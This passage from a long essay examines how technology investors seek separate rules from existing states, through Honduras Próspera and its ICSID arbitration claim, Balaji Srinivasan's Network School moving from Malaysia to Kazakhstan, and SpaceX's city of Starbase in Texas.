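The idea came from the economist Paul Romer, who later became chief economist of the World Bank. Romer argued that many countries stay poor because they have bad rules, and that governments struggle to change rules people already live under. From 2009 he proposed charter cities. A government would set aside empty land for a new city with its own rules, and only people who liked those rules would move there. A richer country might guarantee the rules, so that residents and investors could trust them to last. His model was Hong Kong under British administration.

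Honduras took up the proposal after a coup in 2009. Congress passed a law for "special development regions" in 2011, and opponents filed more than 50 constitutional challenges, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the zones. Romer left the project in 2012, complaining that officials had not told him about a deal with private developers. That October the Supreme Court struck down the law.

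Four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber had ruled against the law. In December, Congress removed all four through a disputed manoeuvre by its president, Juan Orlando Hernández, as Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* recounts. The following month, Congress amended the constitution to allow a slightly modified version, called employment and economic development zones (ZEDEs, their Spanish acronym), and it passed a detailed law later in 2013. A lawyer challenged the new framework, but the Supreme Court, which now included the replacement judges, upheld it in 2014.

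The company behind Próspera stresses how popular these measures were in Congress. The amendment passed by 110 votes to 13 and the law by 102 to 26, according to Honduras Próspera's *Request for Arbitration* (2022). But Congress had just dismissed the judges who blocked its first attempt, so the 2014 ruling is weak evidence that the zones were constitutional. Hernández went on to serve two terms as president of Honduras. A US court later convicted him of drug trafficking, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Honduras Próspera denies any connection to corruption, and nobody has publicly accused it of helping to pass the law.

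The ZEDE law did not include Romer's foreign guarantor. Instead, it gave oversight to a Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices. The Honduran president appointed its members, and many of the first were American conservatives, including the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist and a son of Ronald Reagan.

### How the zone is governed

Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American, and his partners founded Honduras Próspera in Delaware in August 2017. On 29 December the company applied to set up a zone on 188 acres (about three-quarters of a square kilometre) that it had the right to buy, and the committee certified the zone the same day. This chronology comes from ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025). ICSID, the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, is the World Bank body that administers arbitration between states and foreign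 investors.

In August 2018 the committee appointed a technical secretary, the zone's chief official, who issued its charter two days later. Authority passed from the president to the committee to the secretary, and neither future residents nor neighbours voted on the charter. By most published accounts, the zone also has a nine-member council, of which the company names four members and the other five are elected. Decisions need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the company's four members could together block any measure.

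Under the constitution, national law still applied in the zone on sovereignty, the administration of justice, defence, foreign relations, elections and identity documents. The zone could decide most other things. It sets its own tax rates, collects taxes from businesses and passes a small part of the revenue to the central government. A company can choose among several sets of regulations or propose its own. Visitors can pay 25,000 dollars for a gene therapy meant to delay ageing. When Inside Climate News visited, the only other place offering it was Dubai. A developer built a 14-storey tower with a permit from the zone and none from the municipality or the national government.

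The charter also provides for the zone's own police, prosecutors and prisons. Disputes go by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center, a Texas company. Residents have a bill of rights, and in some cases the zone waives the immunity that normally shields a government from lawsuits. Residents can therefore bring claims, which is a form of voice, though Honduras Próspera, the company that runs the development, founded the arbitration center with several American judges and legal scholars.

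By 2024 the company counted more than 220 registered businesses. An "e-resident" can register one without living or working on Roatán, so many of the zone's members are more like customers than townspeople. They can easily take their business elsewhere, so the company has good reason to keep them happy. Someone who cleans the tower or lives beside it has no comparable leverage over the company.

### The village next door

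Crawfish Rock, a fishing village of a few hundred people, begins about a thousand feet from the tower. Most residents are Black Caribbeans whose first language is English. When foreigners first came to describe the project, Luisa Connor and Vanessa Cárdenas assumed it was another hotel. They learned about the ZEDE law by September 2020 and became president and vice-president of the village's community council to oppose the project.

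That month Brimen wanted to hold a public meeting in the village, but the community council asked him not to because of the pandemic. In a voice message to Cárdenas's mother, he accused the two women of violating his rights and warned that "they can end up in jail" unless they withdrew their letter within hours. He held the meeting anyway, and it ended in a scuffle as the police arrived. The company told Inside Climate News that the meeting was outdoors, with appropriate distancing, and was essential for explaining a project that offered the village opportunities.

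The villagers worried most about losing their land, because the 2013 law allowed the state to expropriate property so that a zone could expand. In August 2020, Próspera passed a resolution forbidding itself to benefit from such expropriation, and told residents that it could not legally take their land. Connor and Cárdenas did not trust the promise. They had some reason for caution, since a body can usually repeal its own resolutions, and the villagers had no vote in this one.

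The village was also divided, so the council's opposition did not represent everyone. Próspera employs some villagers, and Ariel Webster, who grew up there and has no job in the zone, said the project had helped. In 2023 the community council hosted government ministers without inviting the company. Próspera's supporters turned up, a brawl broke out, and Cárdenas left with a bloodied nose. Neither supporters nor opponents in the village had chosen the people who made the rules in the zone next door. Their best chance of changing those rules lay in national politics.

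### A contract to outlast a government

On 9 March 2021, Honduras Próspera and the zone's technical secretary signed a legal stability agreement, a contract in which a state promises an investor that existing laws will keep applying to it even if a later legislature changes them. The parties amended the agreement in November 2021, the month Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro, who had campaigned against the zones. Honduras disputes that the agreement binds the state.

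The company says its guarantee lasts 50 years, but the contract doesn't clearly support this. According to the tribunal's summary, the agreement runs until 15 January 2064 or ten years after a repeal of the ZEDE law, whichever comes first. Congress repealed the law in April 2022, so on that wording the protection would end in April 2032.

The company bases its claim to the longer period partly on a treaty between Honduras and Kuwait, which it reads as promising Kuwaiti investors 50 years of legal stability. Honduras also belongs to CAFTA-DR, a free trade agreement with the United States, other Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. That agreement entitles American investors to treatment no worse than investors from other countries receive, so the company argues that it should get the same 50 years. The tribunal has not yet ruled on this argument.

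### Repeal and the first claim

Castro's supporters in Congress passed two decrees against the zones. One repealed the ZEDE law, and Castro signed it on 26 April 2022. The other would have removed the zones from the constitution, but it needed a second two-thirds vote in the next session and never took effect. Neither decree settled the legal status of existing zones. Próspera kept operating and maintained that the old law still applied to it.

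The company wrote to the government in June 2022 to ask for talks and in September to give notice of a claim. The government does not appear to have answered either letter. In December the company filed for arbitration at ICSID, together with its property company and the Próspera Arbitration Center, without first challenging the repeal in a Honduran court.

The claim became famous for its size, with the request putting the possible loss at "as high as" 10.775 billion dollars (10.8 billion in later reports). That was the top of a range starting at several billion, and it assumed that Honduras would keep refusing to honour the guarantee until the rest of the investment was destroyed. Gerardo Torres, then deputy foreign minister, said an award on that scale would "break a state". Nearly two-thirds of Hondurans lived in poverty, and the country already owed 16.5 billion dollars and faced 14 similar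 claims from other investors.

Castro's government then tried exit itself, by withdrawing from ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration body. Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024) reported the first steps at the end of February 2024, and the withdrawal took effect that August. This was too late to affect Próspera's case, which ICSID had registered 18 months earlier.

The Supreme Court gave the government a stronger argument in September 2024, when the full court declared the whole ZEDE framework unconstitutional from the beginning, as if the zones had never had a legal basis. The rector of the national university had challenged the law in July 2021, before Castro's election. Próspera's *Honduran Supreme Court to Decide between Vindicating the Rule of Law* (2024), a statement issued before the final ruling, appealed to the doctrine of acquired rights, under which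 a change in the law does not take away rights that people obtained under the old one. The disagreement is over whether a law that was void from the start could have created such rights.

The company also accuses Castro's government of stacking the Supreme Court before it ruled against the company's side in 2024. The company's opponents make a similar accusation about the replacement of judges before the 2014 decision, which favoured the company's side.

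### What the company is asking for now

The company is now seeking 1.63 billion dollars from Honduras, according to Mealey's *Island City Investors Want Honduras To ‘See Reason’ Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026). Simson's *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras* reported in January 2026 that the company had dropped its earlier demand for as much as 10.7 billion. Many accounts still use the old figure. *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims*, published in April 2026 by IISD, a sustainable development institute, calls the case a 10.8 billion dollar dispute.

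Honduras Próspera makes the new demand in its *Claimants' Memorial* (15 October 2025), the full statement of its case. The company asks first for restitution, meaning a return to its position before the repeal, or alternatively for compensation. To calculate compensation, its experts estimated what the investment would have been worth without the government's measures and subtracted what it is worth now. They used an income approach, which values a business by the profits it could have expected to make, giving less weight to later ones.

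The method is common, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose a zone could have earned 100 million dollars a year for 40 years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, which reduces the value of a payment by about a tenth for each year of delay, those profits are worth about 978 million dollars today. With only ten years of protection, they are worth 614 million. If investors regard the project as risky and demand a return of 20 per cent, the full 40 years are worth only about 500 million. The length of the guarantee and the risk of a new city in a poor country can therefore affect the valuation as much as anything built on the site.

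The current demand is about 15 per cent of the original maximum. Part of the fall may be because Próspera is still in business, since the original figure was based on its total destruction. The current demand still equals about a quarter of what the Honduran state spent in 2022. It is also up to eleven times the amount invested in the zones, which the company said in 2024 was at least 150 million dollars.

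### A way round the Honduran courts

Honduras's first defence was that the company should have gone to Honduran courts before turning to ICSID. When Honduras approved the ICSID convention in 1988, it inserted a paragraph requiring investors to exhaust local remedies, meaning they had to pursue their case through the country's own authorities and courts first. The paragraph appeared between the last article and the signatures. Honduras had never notified ICSID of the requirement, and it seems not to have raised it in four earlier cases.

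In February 2025 the tribunal accepted that the paragraph was valid but ruled that Honduras had later waived it. Before going to arbitration under CAFTA-DR, investors must give up any right to start or continue local proceedings. The tribunal reasoned that Honduras could not require a company both to finish a case in its courts and to abandon that case. It added that local proceedings would have been futile because the Supreme Court had by then ruled against the zones.

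Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*, an analysis on the publisher's arbitration blog, calls the first argument hasty. An investor has three years to bring a claim under CAFTA-DR, so it could spend part of that time in local courts and give up its remaining rights there only when it turns to arbitration. The Supreme Court did rule on the framework less than three years after the repeal. The criticism is fair, but it would probably not have changed the result, because the tribunal could still have relied on futility.

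Honduras then raised six further objections and asked the tribunal to decide them before the main case. It argued that the dispute touched its essential security interests and that the company had not set up the zone lawfully even under the ZEDE law. The tribunal refused the request in March 2026. According to ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the two main objections were bound up with the facts of the dispute, and the other four could not dispose of all the claims. The tribunal did not reject the objections, so Honduras can still win on any of them. Law360's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) reported the order in April and put the claim at 1.6 billion dollars.

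### A friendlier government

By then Honduras had a new president, Nasry Asfura of the National Party, which had created the zones. He signed the ICSID convention again on 6 March 2026, and said in ICSID's announcement (2026) that rejoining would give investors the predictability they needed. Honduras completed its return in August, but this did not revive the ZEDE law. In September, Cruz (2026) still described the special zones as legally void in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*.

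The government has nonetheless begun working with Próspera. On 17 July the secretary for economic development, Eddy Ordóñez, signed an agreement with Jorge Colindres, the zone's technical secretary. Pineda (2026), in *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, says the agreement recognises the zone as an intermediary with international investors. He asks why the president would lend legitimacy to something the Supreme Court has declared unconstitutional. He also objects that Próspera will promote energy, tourism and data centres at its second site, Satuyé, on the mainland, without consulting the Afro-Indigenous Garífuna people who live there.

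In early July Próspera announced a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German firm Merck KGaA, as La Prensa reported in *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). The same month, Indigenous leaders in La Mosquitia, in eastern Honduras, denounced a "Ciudad Blanca Tech Park" that a company called New Land had promoted there. They compared it with the ZEDEs and said nobody had consulted their communities, according to Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026).

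In late 2026 Próspera had a ministry as a partner, but not every part of the state had come to support it. The Supreme Court had ruled that the zone should never have existed, and in September the attorney general's office filed a complaint against two people linked to it. The company responded by proposing talks with that office and other institutions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). In late October Tercera Información described a renewed offensive to privatise parts of the country and said popular movements were mobilising against it.

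Although the timing fits, the claim may not have frightened Honduras into changing course. Asfura's party had supported the zones long before anyone sued over them, and a government that wanted foreign investment might have changed course without a claim.

### Who should bear the cost of a change of mind

The best case for a stability agreement is that investors lose bargaining power once they build. Before building, a company can credibly threaten to go to another country. Once it has put up a tower that it cannot move, the government can raise taxes or withdraw permits with less fear that the company will leave. An investor who foresees this will stay away or demand a guarantee first. Honduras was poor, violent and short of foreign capital, so its guarantee had to be unusually strong to persuade investors. On this view, Castro's government was free to refuse new zones, but not to break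 promises to investors who had already spent their money.

Evidence for the benefits comes mostly from the company. In 2022 it claimed hundreds of jobs in construction, maintenance and office work, and said it was on track to invest more than half a billion dollars by 2025. In a 2024 statement it said thousands of jobs were at risk, though that figure seems to cover the wider group of businesses and zones. Even accurate totals would not show how many jobs would have existed without special rules, since hotels and holiday homes also employ people on Roatán.

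Critics object that the promise bound people who had no part in making it. It was meant to last for decades, though voters can replace a government in four years. Hondurans used voice when they organised and elected a president who opposed the zones, and Congress repealed the law. Próspera went on operating, and taxpayers may now have to pay 1.63 billion dollars. If the company had, say, a 30 per cent chance of winning the full amount, the expected cost of the repeal would be 489 million dollars. A government might sensibly give way to avoid that cost, even if most of its citizens wanted the zone closed.

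All long-term promises bind later governments to some extent, and a state that could cancel its debts after every election would soon have no lenders. The critics' argument is stronger here because of how officials made the promise. A technical secretary appointed by an unelected committee signed it, under a law that Congress passed after removing the judges who opposed it. The villagers of Crawfish Rock had also invested everything they owned in one place, but they were offered no 50-year guarantee of stability.

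### Leaving one state with the help of another

Honduras Próspera has exited much of ordinary government through exemptions from particular laws. It has its own taxes, building permits and medical rules, and it can take disputes with Honduras outside the country's courts. This form of exit has lasted longer than anything the seasteaders achieved.

Próspera depends on states. Honduras amended its constitution to allow the zone, and the company describes Próspera as a Honduran public authority, similar to a municipality. All three claimants are companies from Delaware or Texas, and they could not invoke CAFTA-DR without US nationality. Unlike the couple in the cabin off Phuket, Próspera's founders could use a treaty between governments and an arbitration system that belongs to the World Bank Group. They left one part of the state system by relying on another. Their claim is also a form of voice,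 because they are asking a tribunal to hold Honduras to its commitments.

A libertarian can accept Próspera's use of arbitration, which enforces its contracts much as Nozick's minimal state would have done. But that state would also have protected the neighbours. An ICSID tribunal hears claims between an investor and a state, and other people need its permission to address it. Three groups or individuals applied for permission in January 2025, and the tribunal turned them down for the time being.

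## The Network School in Malaysia and Kazakhstan

Próspera's founders obtained a legal framework before looking for residents. In *The Network State* (2022), which developed the ideas of his 2013 talk, Balaji Srinivasan recommended gathering people first and seeking official recognition last. In 2024 he opened the Network School, a residential community in a Malaysian hotel, as a prototype. The local council closed it in July 2026, and within about a day Srinivasan had signed an agreement to open a campus in Kazakhstan.

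### From online community to recognised state

Srinivasan sets out four stages for building a network state in the chapter *On Network States* of *The Network State*. A founder starts with a startup society, an online community whose members share a moral conviction that most other people reject. This conviction may be a traditional religion or a belief as modest as "sugar is bad". When the members can act together, they become a network union. They then pool their money to buy homes, offices and shops around the world, which makes them a network archipelago. The archipelago becomes a network state if an existing government recognises it diplomatically. Srinivasan compares this to a young company that grows until a stock exchange agrees to list it.

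To persuade governments to recognise it, the society would publish a continuous census of its people, income and property on a blockchain, a shared ledger that outsiders can check. He suggests that a society might start to deserve recognition with 100,000 people, more than ten billion dollars of annual income and ten million square metres of land. Those figures imply an average income of more than 100,000 dollars per person, including children, so he has a prosperous population in mind.

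Srinivasan thinks many libertarians fail to see why recognition matters. Without it, he writes, any government can invade, and the community has no lawful authority over its own land. Even recognition is little more than a non-binding promise not to invade. Until a startup society is recognized, it leaves physical crime to the police of the surrounding country. So by his own account, the first three stages all take place under that country's law.

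### Who would make the rules

A founder would run the network state as chief executive, with a team of engineers. They would write its laws in code, and computers would enforce them. Members would join by signing a "social smart contract" that would give the administrators limited control over their digital property. After an online trial, the administrators could freeze an offender's deposit and temporarily lock her out of the community's buildings.

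Srinivasan accepts that a community could decide by majority vote, which he calls "51% democracy", or practise "100% democracy", in which everyone has chosen to move in and can move out at any time. He considers any form of government legitimate if the governed consent to it. The main restraint on a bad administrator is the members' freedom to leave and to found their own society.

His example is the car maker Ford. Customers do not care how Ford manages its internal affairs, and employees who dislike the arrangements can quit. Ford is an awkward choice because its American workers have bargained through a union since 1941, rather than relying only on quitting. Srinivasan also admits that the reasoning is trickier for Google, because most people cannot avoid it completely and might want "some kind of say" in how it is run, but he sets it aside as an edge case.

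That case mattered most to Hirschman. As a network state succeeded, it would also tend to move from Ford's position towards Google's. Its members would have bought homes there, put down deposits and built their work and friendships around it.

### A hotel in Forest City

Forest City stands on reclaimed land in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. The Chinese developer Country Garden planned it for 700,000 people but completed only about 15 per cent, as Ang reports in *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (2026). By 2025 about 10,000 people had moved in, according to the American magazine The Point, which sent a reporter there that October. The Malaysian government had tried to revive the development by making it a special financial zone with very low taxes. In September 2024, Srinivasan moved 128 people into one of its hotels.

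In early 2025, Srinivasan turned the 90-day pilot into a year-long programme. For about 1,500 dollars a month, residents got a room, meals, a gym and a timetable of workshops and programming contests. Some told The Straits Times, a Singaporean newspaper, that similar programmes in Silicon Valley or the United Arab Emirates cost three to five times as much. The school's director told The Point that about 250 people lived there and that he hoped for a thousand. CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that several hundred people later lived there at a time. Even 400 residents would have been less than half a per cent of the population that Srinivasan thought might earn recognition.

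In 2025, The Japan Times described the campus as an experiment in startup societies, where technology entrepreneurs wrote software, exercised and studied a plan for creating new sovereign states. Srinivasan expected many of them to found their own societies and promised to fund the best. He wrote that applicants who respected established institutions, or were respected by them, were less suitable.

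### What residents could do about the mould

About a month after the school opened, residents confronted Srinivasan about mould in the hotel. The Point later obtained recordings of the meeting and a copy of the residents' contract, which contained a non-disclosure agreement aimed at the mainstream press. Several people said they were having health problems. One asked Srinivasan how likely it was that all of Forest City would have to be torn down. He answered that he would not be there if he thought the mould was a big deal, and called the alarm "a social contagion". An employee then presented a five-step plan for dealing with it.

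Four days later, Srinivasan announced at another meeting that he was relaunching the community as a "tech tribe" that would specialise in rescuing distressed property. Residents could "double opt in or opt out". Those who opted in would volunteer for one, ten or a hundred hours a week, and the rest would "leave as friends". The Point reported that several left by choice and that the school expelled dissenters. Srinivasan did not answer its questions, but he has said elsewhere that the school was dealing with the humidity.

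Under Srinivasan's theory, the second meeting was proper because he had changed the terms and asked everyone to consent again. But the residents angriest about the mould were also the most likely to press for repairs, like the keen parents in Hirschman's school example, and Srinivasan was asking them to leave.

The complaints may still have done some good. A year later the reporter saw no mould, only a great many dehumidifiers.

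One student at the school worried more about what would happen when leaving became expensive. He told The Point that companies that govern towns can let their service decline just as online platforms do, and asked what kind of user is "more locked in than a homeowner". A guest who dislikes the mould can leave and lose at most the rest of a month's fee, but someone who had paid 150,000 dollars for a flat would need to find a buyer, and potential buyers would probably have heard about the mould.

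### From official welcome to closure

In the spring of 2026 the school seemed to have the government's support. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, visited it on 17 April and praised it online as evidence of the country's appeal to technology workers. The post later disappeared. Malay Mail's *'Network School' project in Johor by ex-Coinbase tech chief draws govt interest* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, says that Srinivasan also met officials privately that month. He showed them a redesign of the country's visa application system and suggested fast-track visas for the school's participants. Some Malaysians asked online why a minister was encouraging someone with Srinivasan's ideas about alternatives to existing states.

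On 10 July an advertisement described the school as being on a "man-made island near Singapore", and social media users worked out that the island was in Malaysia. The same day a pro-Palestinian group accused the school on Instagram of bringing Israelis into the country. Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with Israel and generally bars holders of Israeli passports, but The Point notes that it does not explicitly forbid Israelis to enter on a second country's passport. Srinivasan had once called his strategy "tech Zionism", which did not help him in Malaysia, where sympathy for the Palestinians is strong.

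Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, called for a federal investigation. On 15 July the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said Malaysia would immediately deport any Israeli citizens involved with the school. Officials inspected the residents' travel documents and found no violations, but kept the investigation open. According to the foreign minister, they ordered one American-Israeli dual citizen to leave, and the US State Department summoned Malaysia's ambassador to explain.

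Srinivasan replied on X on 16 July that there were "two paths forward". He requested an audience with the prime minister's office to discuss a memorandum of understanding if Malaysia still wanted technology investment and wanted him to revitalise Forest City. *Balaji Srinivasan’s Tech Cult Threatens Malaysia* quotes the post at length. It appeared in The Nerd Reich, the journalist Gil Duran's openly hostile newsletter about the network state movement. Srinivasan also posted a 32-minute video in which he said that his companies had invested more than 100 million ringgit (about 25 million dollars) in Malaysia and suggested that he could take the school elsewhere. He threatened to freeze further investment.

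He did not get the meeting. On 21 July the Iskandar Puteri City Council revoked the school's business licence, effective the next day, and ordered it to stop all activities. The council said the school had broken its licence conditions and was running other kinds of business in premises licensed for office use. The state government supported the decision.

The council's stated grounds concerned the licence, not passports, and it may well have been right about them. But the school had operated in Forest City for nearly two years, so public anger explains the timing better than the licence issue does. Malaysians who objected to the school had used voice, and it had worked within eleven days, even though inspectors had found no support for the accusation that started the campaign.

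### Why the threat failed

Leaving was easy for Srinivasan. He said that several countries had offered to host the school, and within hours of the closure order he posted a video of himself signing the agreement in Kazakhstan. He had probably begun arranging it before the order. His threat to leave was therefore credible, but Johor did not give way because, like the autonomous state in Clark and colleagues' game, it depended too little on the party threatening to leave.

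Duran had reasonably argued before the closure that Johor's desperation to fill Forest City gave Srinivasan leverage, but the sums were small. If 300 residents each paid $1,500 a month, the school took in about $5.4 million a year. The $25 million Srinivasan said his companies had invested in Malaysia was about 0.5 per cent of the nearly $5 billion already spent on Forest City. Johor also had other hopes for the site. It had included Forest City in a new economic zone shared with Singapore and was courting family offices, the firms that manage rich families' money.

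Srinivasan tried to strengthen the threat by presenting himself as a voice for the global technology industry and mentioning Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Duran points out that none of these companies had commented on the dispute. Srinivasan could certainly withdraw only his own money and whatever he could persuade his friends to withhold.

Making the threat in public probably hurt Srinivasan as well. In April, officials could have given the school faster visas without attracting much attention. By mid-July the prime minister had promised deportations, and signing a memorandum would have looked like giving in to a foreign investor during an investigation. Srinivasan may have taken the friendly visits in the spring as a sign that Malaysia needed him, but they are just as consistent with a government that liked having the school as long as it caused no trouble.

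### The campus in Kazakhstan

Srinivasan's memorandum with Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development runs for five years and provides for joint events and programming contests, and possibly a Network State conference. Srinivasan said the new campus would come with quicker visas and an easier way for companies to move their legal home to Kazakhstan. The ministry hoped to attract specialists, companies and investment. A few days later, Forbes.kz's *Технологический хаб для развития ИИ и стартапов создадут в Казахстане* (2026) reported plans for a technology hub that the school would help build.

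The school officially opened in early September at Alem.ai, an artificial intelligence centre in the capital, Astana, and a deputy prime minister attended. According to a report by the Kazakh television channel «Астана» телеарнасы, *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026), the school offers workspaces, courses, sports facilities and a separate programme for families with children, and could in time become a testing ground for new kinds of technology community. Fernandez (2026), in *Qué pinta Farcaster en el proyecto de Balaji en Kazajistán*, described a plan in October for communities with housing, training, jobs and blockchain technology.

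On 4 November President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev received Srinivasan and welcomed the school's launch. He thanked Srinivasan for supporting an AI film festival in Astana and awarded him the Order of Dostyk ("friendship"), second class, for his contribution to artificial intelligence and innovation. These details come from the president's own press service, as reported in Время's *Токаев принял основателя Network School* (2026).

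The Kazakh reports of the opening and the meeting emphasize cooperation but don't include how many people live at the new school. They also don't mention any power to make laws or settle disputes, which Próspera had from the start. A memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions and contains little that either side can enforce. The seasteaders had one with French Polynesia, and it expired. If a later Kazakh government changes its mind, Srinivasan may have little more protection than he had in Johor.

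### Another host or the same dependence

Patri Friedman, whose venture firm invests in such projects, suggested to The Point that the closure supported Srinivasan's view that physical location matters less than it used to. Friedman expected that there would always be another state to make a deal with and another leader who wanted technology workers. Joshua Dávila, a crypto researcher with ties to the school, thought instead that the closure might show network states are bound to fail, because their founders treat cultures as interchangeable and assume that money can solve any problem with the locals.

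Friedman's argument about survival is the stronger one. The school lost its campus and had a new host within about a day, and governments do seem to compete for such projects. But Srinivasan could move quickly partly because he had not got very far with his own plan. The school had moved into a finished hotel and filled it with paying guests. At the plan's later archipelago stage, members are supposed to buy property, which they could not move from Johor to Astana.

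Srinivasan's answer is to spread the property across countries, so that a network with sites in twenty could lose one and keep nineteen. That protects the network better than it protects the people who own homes at the lost site. The remaining sites would still need their host governments' permission, at least until governments recognized the network, and the experience in Johor gives little reason to think they are close to doing so.

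The move is weaker evidence for the claim that exit makes governments better. So far, neither Johor nor Malaysia appears to have changed its rules to win the school back. Kazakhstan did offer quicker visas and easier company transfers, but it did so to attract a well-known investor, and these terms mainly help newcomers. People who never join the campus may also benefit if it trains local engineers and brings in employers.

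Members had little say in the move. Srinivasan chose the new country, and they could follow him or go elsewhere. The school officially opened in Astana about six weeks after the closure in Johor. The Point describes town halls and a private group chat where Forest City residents complained, but mentions no elected body that could overrule the founder. Foreign residents also could not vote in Malaysian elections and cannot vote in Kazakhstan's.

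A founder in this position also has reason to prefer hosts less exposed to public protest. Malaysian politicians turned against the school soon after their voters did. Tokayev faces much less pressure from voters or the press, so Astana may be safer for the school than Johor was, as long as he remains pleased with it.

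## Starbase, Freedom Cities and tech elites in the federal government

Abroad, Srinivasan had to make deals with whoever governed. In the United States, tech elites who want separate rules are often citizens as well as investors, and some have used ordinary forms of voice, such as voting and holding public office, to gain partial exit.

In 2021 Nevada's governor, Steve Sisolak, proposed "Innovation Zones" to revive the state's economy. A technology company that bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion could have formed a local government with its own taxes, courts and school districts. The idea came from the cryptocurrency millionaire Jeffrey Berns, according to *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025). Berns's company already owned a larger tract east of Reno, and few others could have met the land requirement. Officials in Storey County, which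 would have lost control of the site, opposed the plan. Sisolak soon backed down, and the proposal never became law.

### A city with 283 voters

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had an easier route in Texas, where residents can petition for a vote on making their area a city. SpaceX builds, tests and launches its Starship rocket on the Gulf coast, about 20 miles outside Brownsville. By early 2025 it owned nearly all the houses in the old beach village next to its main building. Its employees signed a petition, and on 3 May 2025 voters approved the City of Starbase by 212 to 6, as The Texas Tribune reported.

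Only 283 people were eligible to vote in the election that made Starbase a city. The Texas Newsroom, a collaboration of public radio stations, compared the voter list with LinkedIn profiles and social media posts. More than three in five voters worked for SpaceX and another 20 had signed the petition, according to *SpaceX's Starbase becomes a new Texas city after landslide election*. Together they made up at least two-thirds of the electorate. The share connected to the company was probably higher, because this method misses employees who don't post about their jobs and people who live with an employee. The three candidates to lead the city all had ties to SpaceX and ran unopposed.

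The new city took responsibility for roads and utilities that the company had already been managing. It could also adopt looser zoning rules than the county's to fit more homes on the same land. *Starbase, home to SpaceX, launches hiring for new police department* (Putman, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the city began hiring six police officers and two sergeants, who would patrol in Cybertrucks made by Musk's car company, Tesla. *Elon Musk's Texas city Starbase staffing up to build its own government* (Koithan, 2026) reports that the city of about 500 people was also looking for a part-time judge, a clerk and a prosecutor.

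Most Texas cities have powers like these. Atal and colleagues cite promotional documents which claimed that a company town could appoint its own environmental regulators and protect SpaceX from lawsuits by non-residents. But a Texas city cannot exempt a company from state or federal environmental law, and SpaceX still needs a federal licence to launch. As a city, Starbase also has to hold open meetings and release public records, which SpaceX, as a private company, did not have to do.

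### Who can close the beach

The most disputed power is the power to close Boca Chica Beach, a public beach where local people fish, camp and drive. The Carrizo/Comecrudo Tribe of Texas regards the surrounding land as sacred. The beach has to be empty whenever SpaceX tests or launches a rocket. A 2013 state law allowed closures for launches, and county commissioners decided when to close the beach. They said they worked well with SpaceX and saw no reason to change the arrangement.

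SpaceX nevertheless backed a bill to let Starbase decide on the closures. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that several versions failed in the 2025 session before lawmakers added the measure at the last minute to a bill about the Texas Space Commission. Any of Cameron County's more than 400,000 residents who disliked the closures could vote against a commissioner, whereas Starbase's officials answer to a few hundred voters, most of whom need the launches to go ahead.

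The city also drafted rules for gatherings on the beach. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), organisers would need a city permit for a gathering that might affect beach access or the dunes and involved amplified sound, vehicles, structures or more than 25 people. A few dozen activists rallied on the beach against the new city on the day of the incorporation vote, and a similar rally might need that city's permission under the draft rules.

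The environmental group SaveRGV had already sued over the closures in 2021, arguing that they violated a constitutional amendment guaranteeing public access to beaches, which 77 per cent of Texas voters had approved in 2009. The Sierra Club and the tribe later joined the case. At a hearing in March 2026, the state's lawyers argued that daily closures would restrict the right but that a few a month did not, according to the Sierra Club's *Texas Supreme Court Hears Case Challenging SpaceX Beach Closures at Boca Chica* (2026). Federal approval allows up to 25 launches a year, or about two a month, but tests also close the beach. The South Texas Environmental Justice Network (2026) told the court that giving Starbase and the Space Commission a role in deciding on closures would lead to more of them.

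The court ruled unanimously in June that the amendment gave private groups no right to sue (Langford and Lindell, 2026, *Texas Supreme Court blocks bid to stop SpaceX beach closures*). It did not decide whether the closures were constitutional. The ruling left enforcement to the state, whose attorney general had intervened to defend the closure law. The judges left room for the tribe to bring a separate claim that the closures interfere with its religion.

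### More land for the city and the company

In September 2026 Starbase finished annexing about 7,100 acres, bringing the city to more than 8,000 acres, according to *SpaceX’s futuristic city of Starbase finalizes massive 7,100-acre annexation* (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026). Annexation changes which city governs the land but not who owns it. *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported that officials told neighbouring landowners a larger city could coordinate better with state and federal agencies.

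Other governments also accommodated SpaceX. Brownsville's leaders met on a Saturday and released 444 acres from the city's limits, a deal that activists called rushed and secretive (Koithan, 2026, *Activists call foul over SpaceX's secretive and rushed land deal*). A federal court refused to block a deal that would give SpaceX more than 700 acres of a wildlife refuge in exchange for 683 acres of private land (Rowe, 2026, *Federal court allows SpaceX and Federal Government to proceed*).

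SpaceX also wanted to buy about 1,300 acres that appear to include much or all of Boca Chica State Park. A leaked draft agenda made the proposal public, and the state parks department tried to keep the document from being released (Garcia and Martinez, *Texans fear SpaceX will control Boca Chica*, 2026). The final November agenda left out the proposal. Gina Hinojosa, who had criticised the sale, then defeated Governor Greg Abbott and asked the department to take no action before she took office (San Angelo LIVE!, *SpaceX Reveals Details on Proposal to Buy Boca Chica State Park*, 2026).

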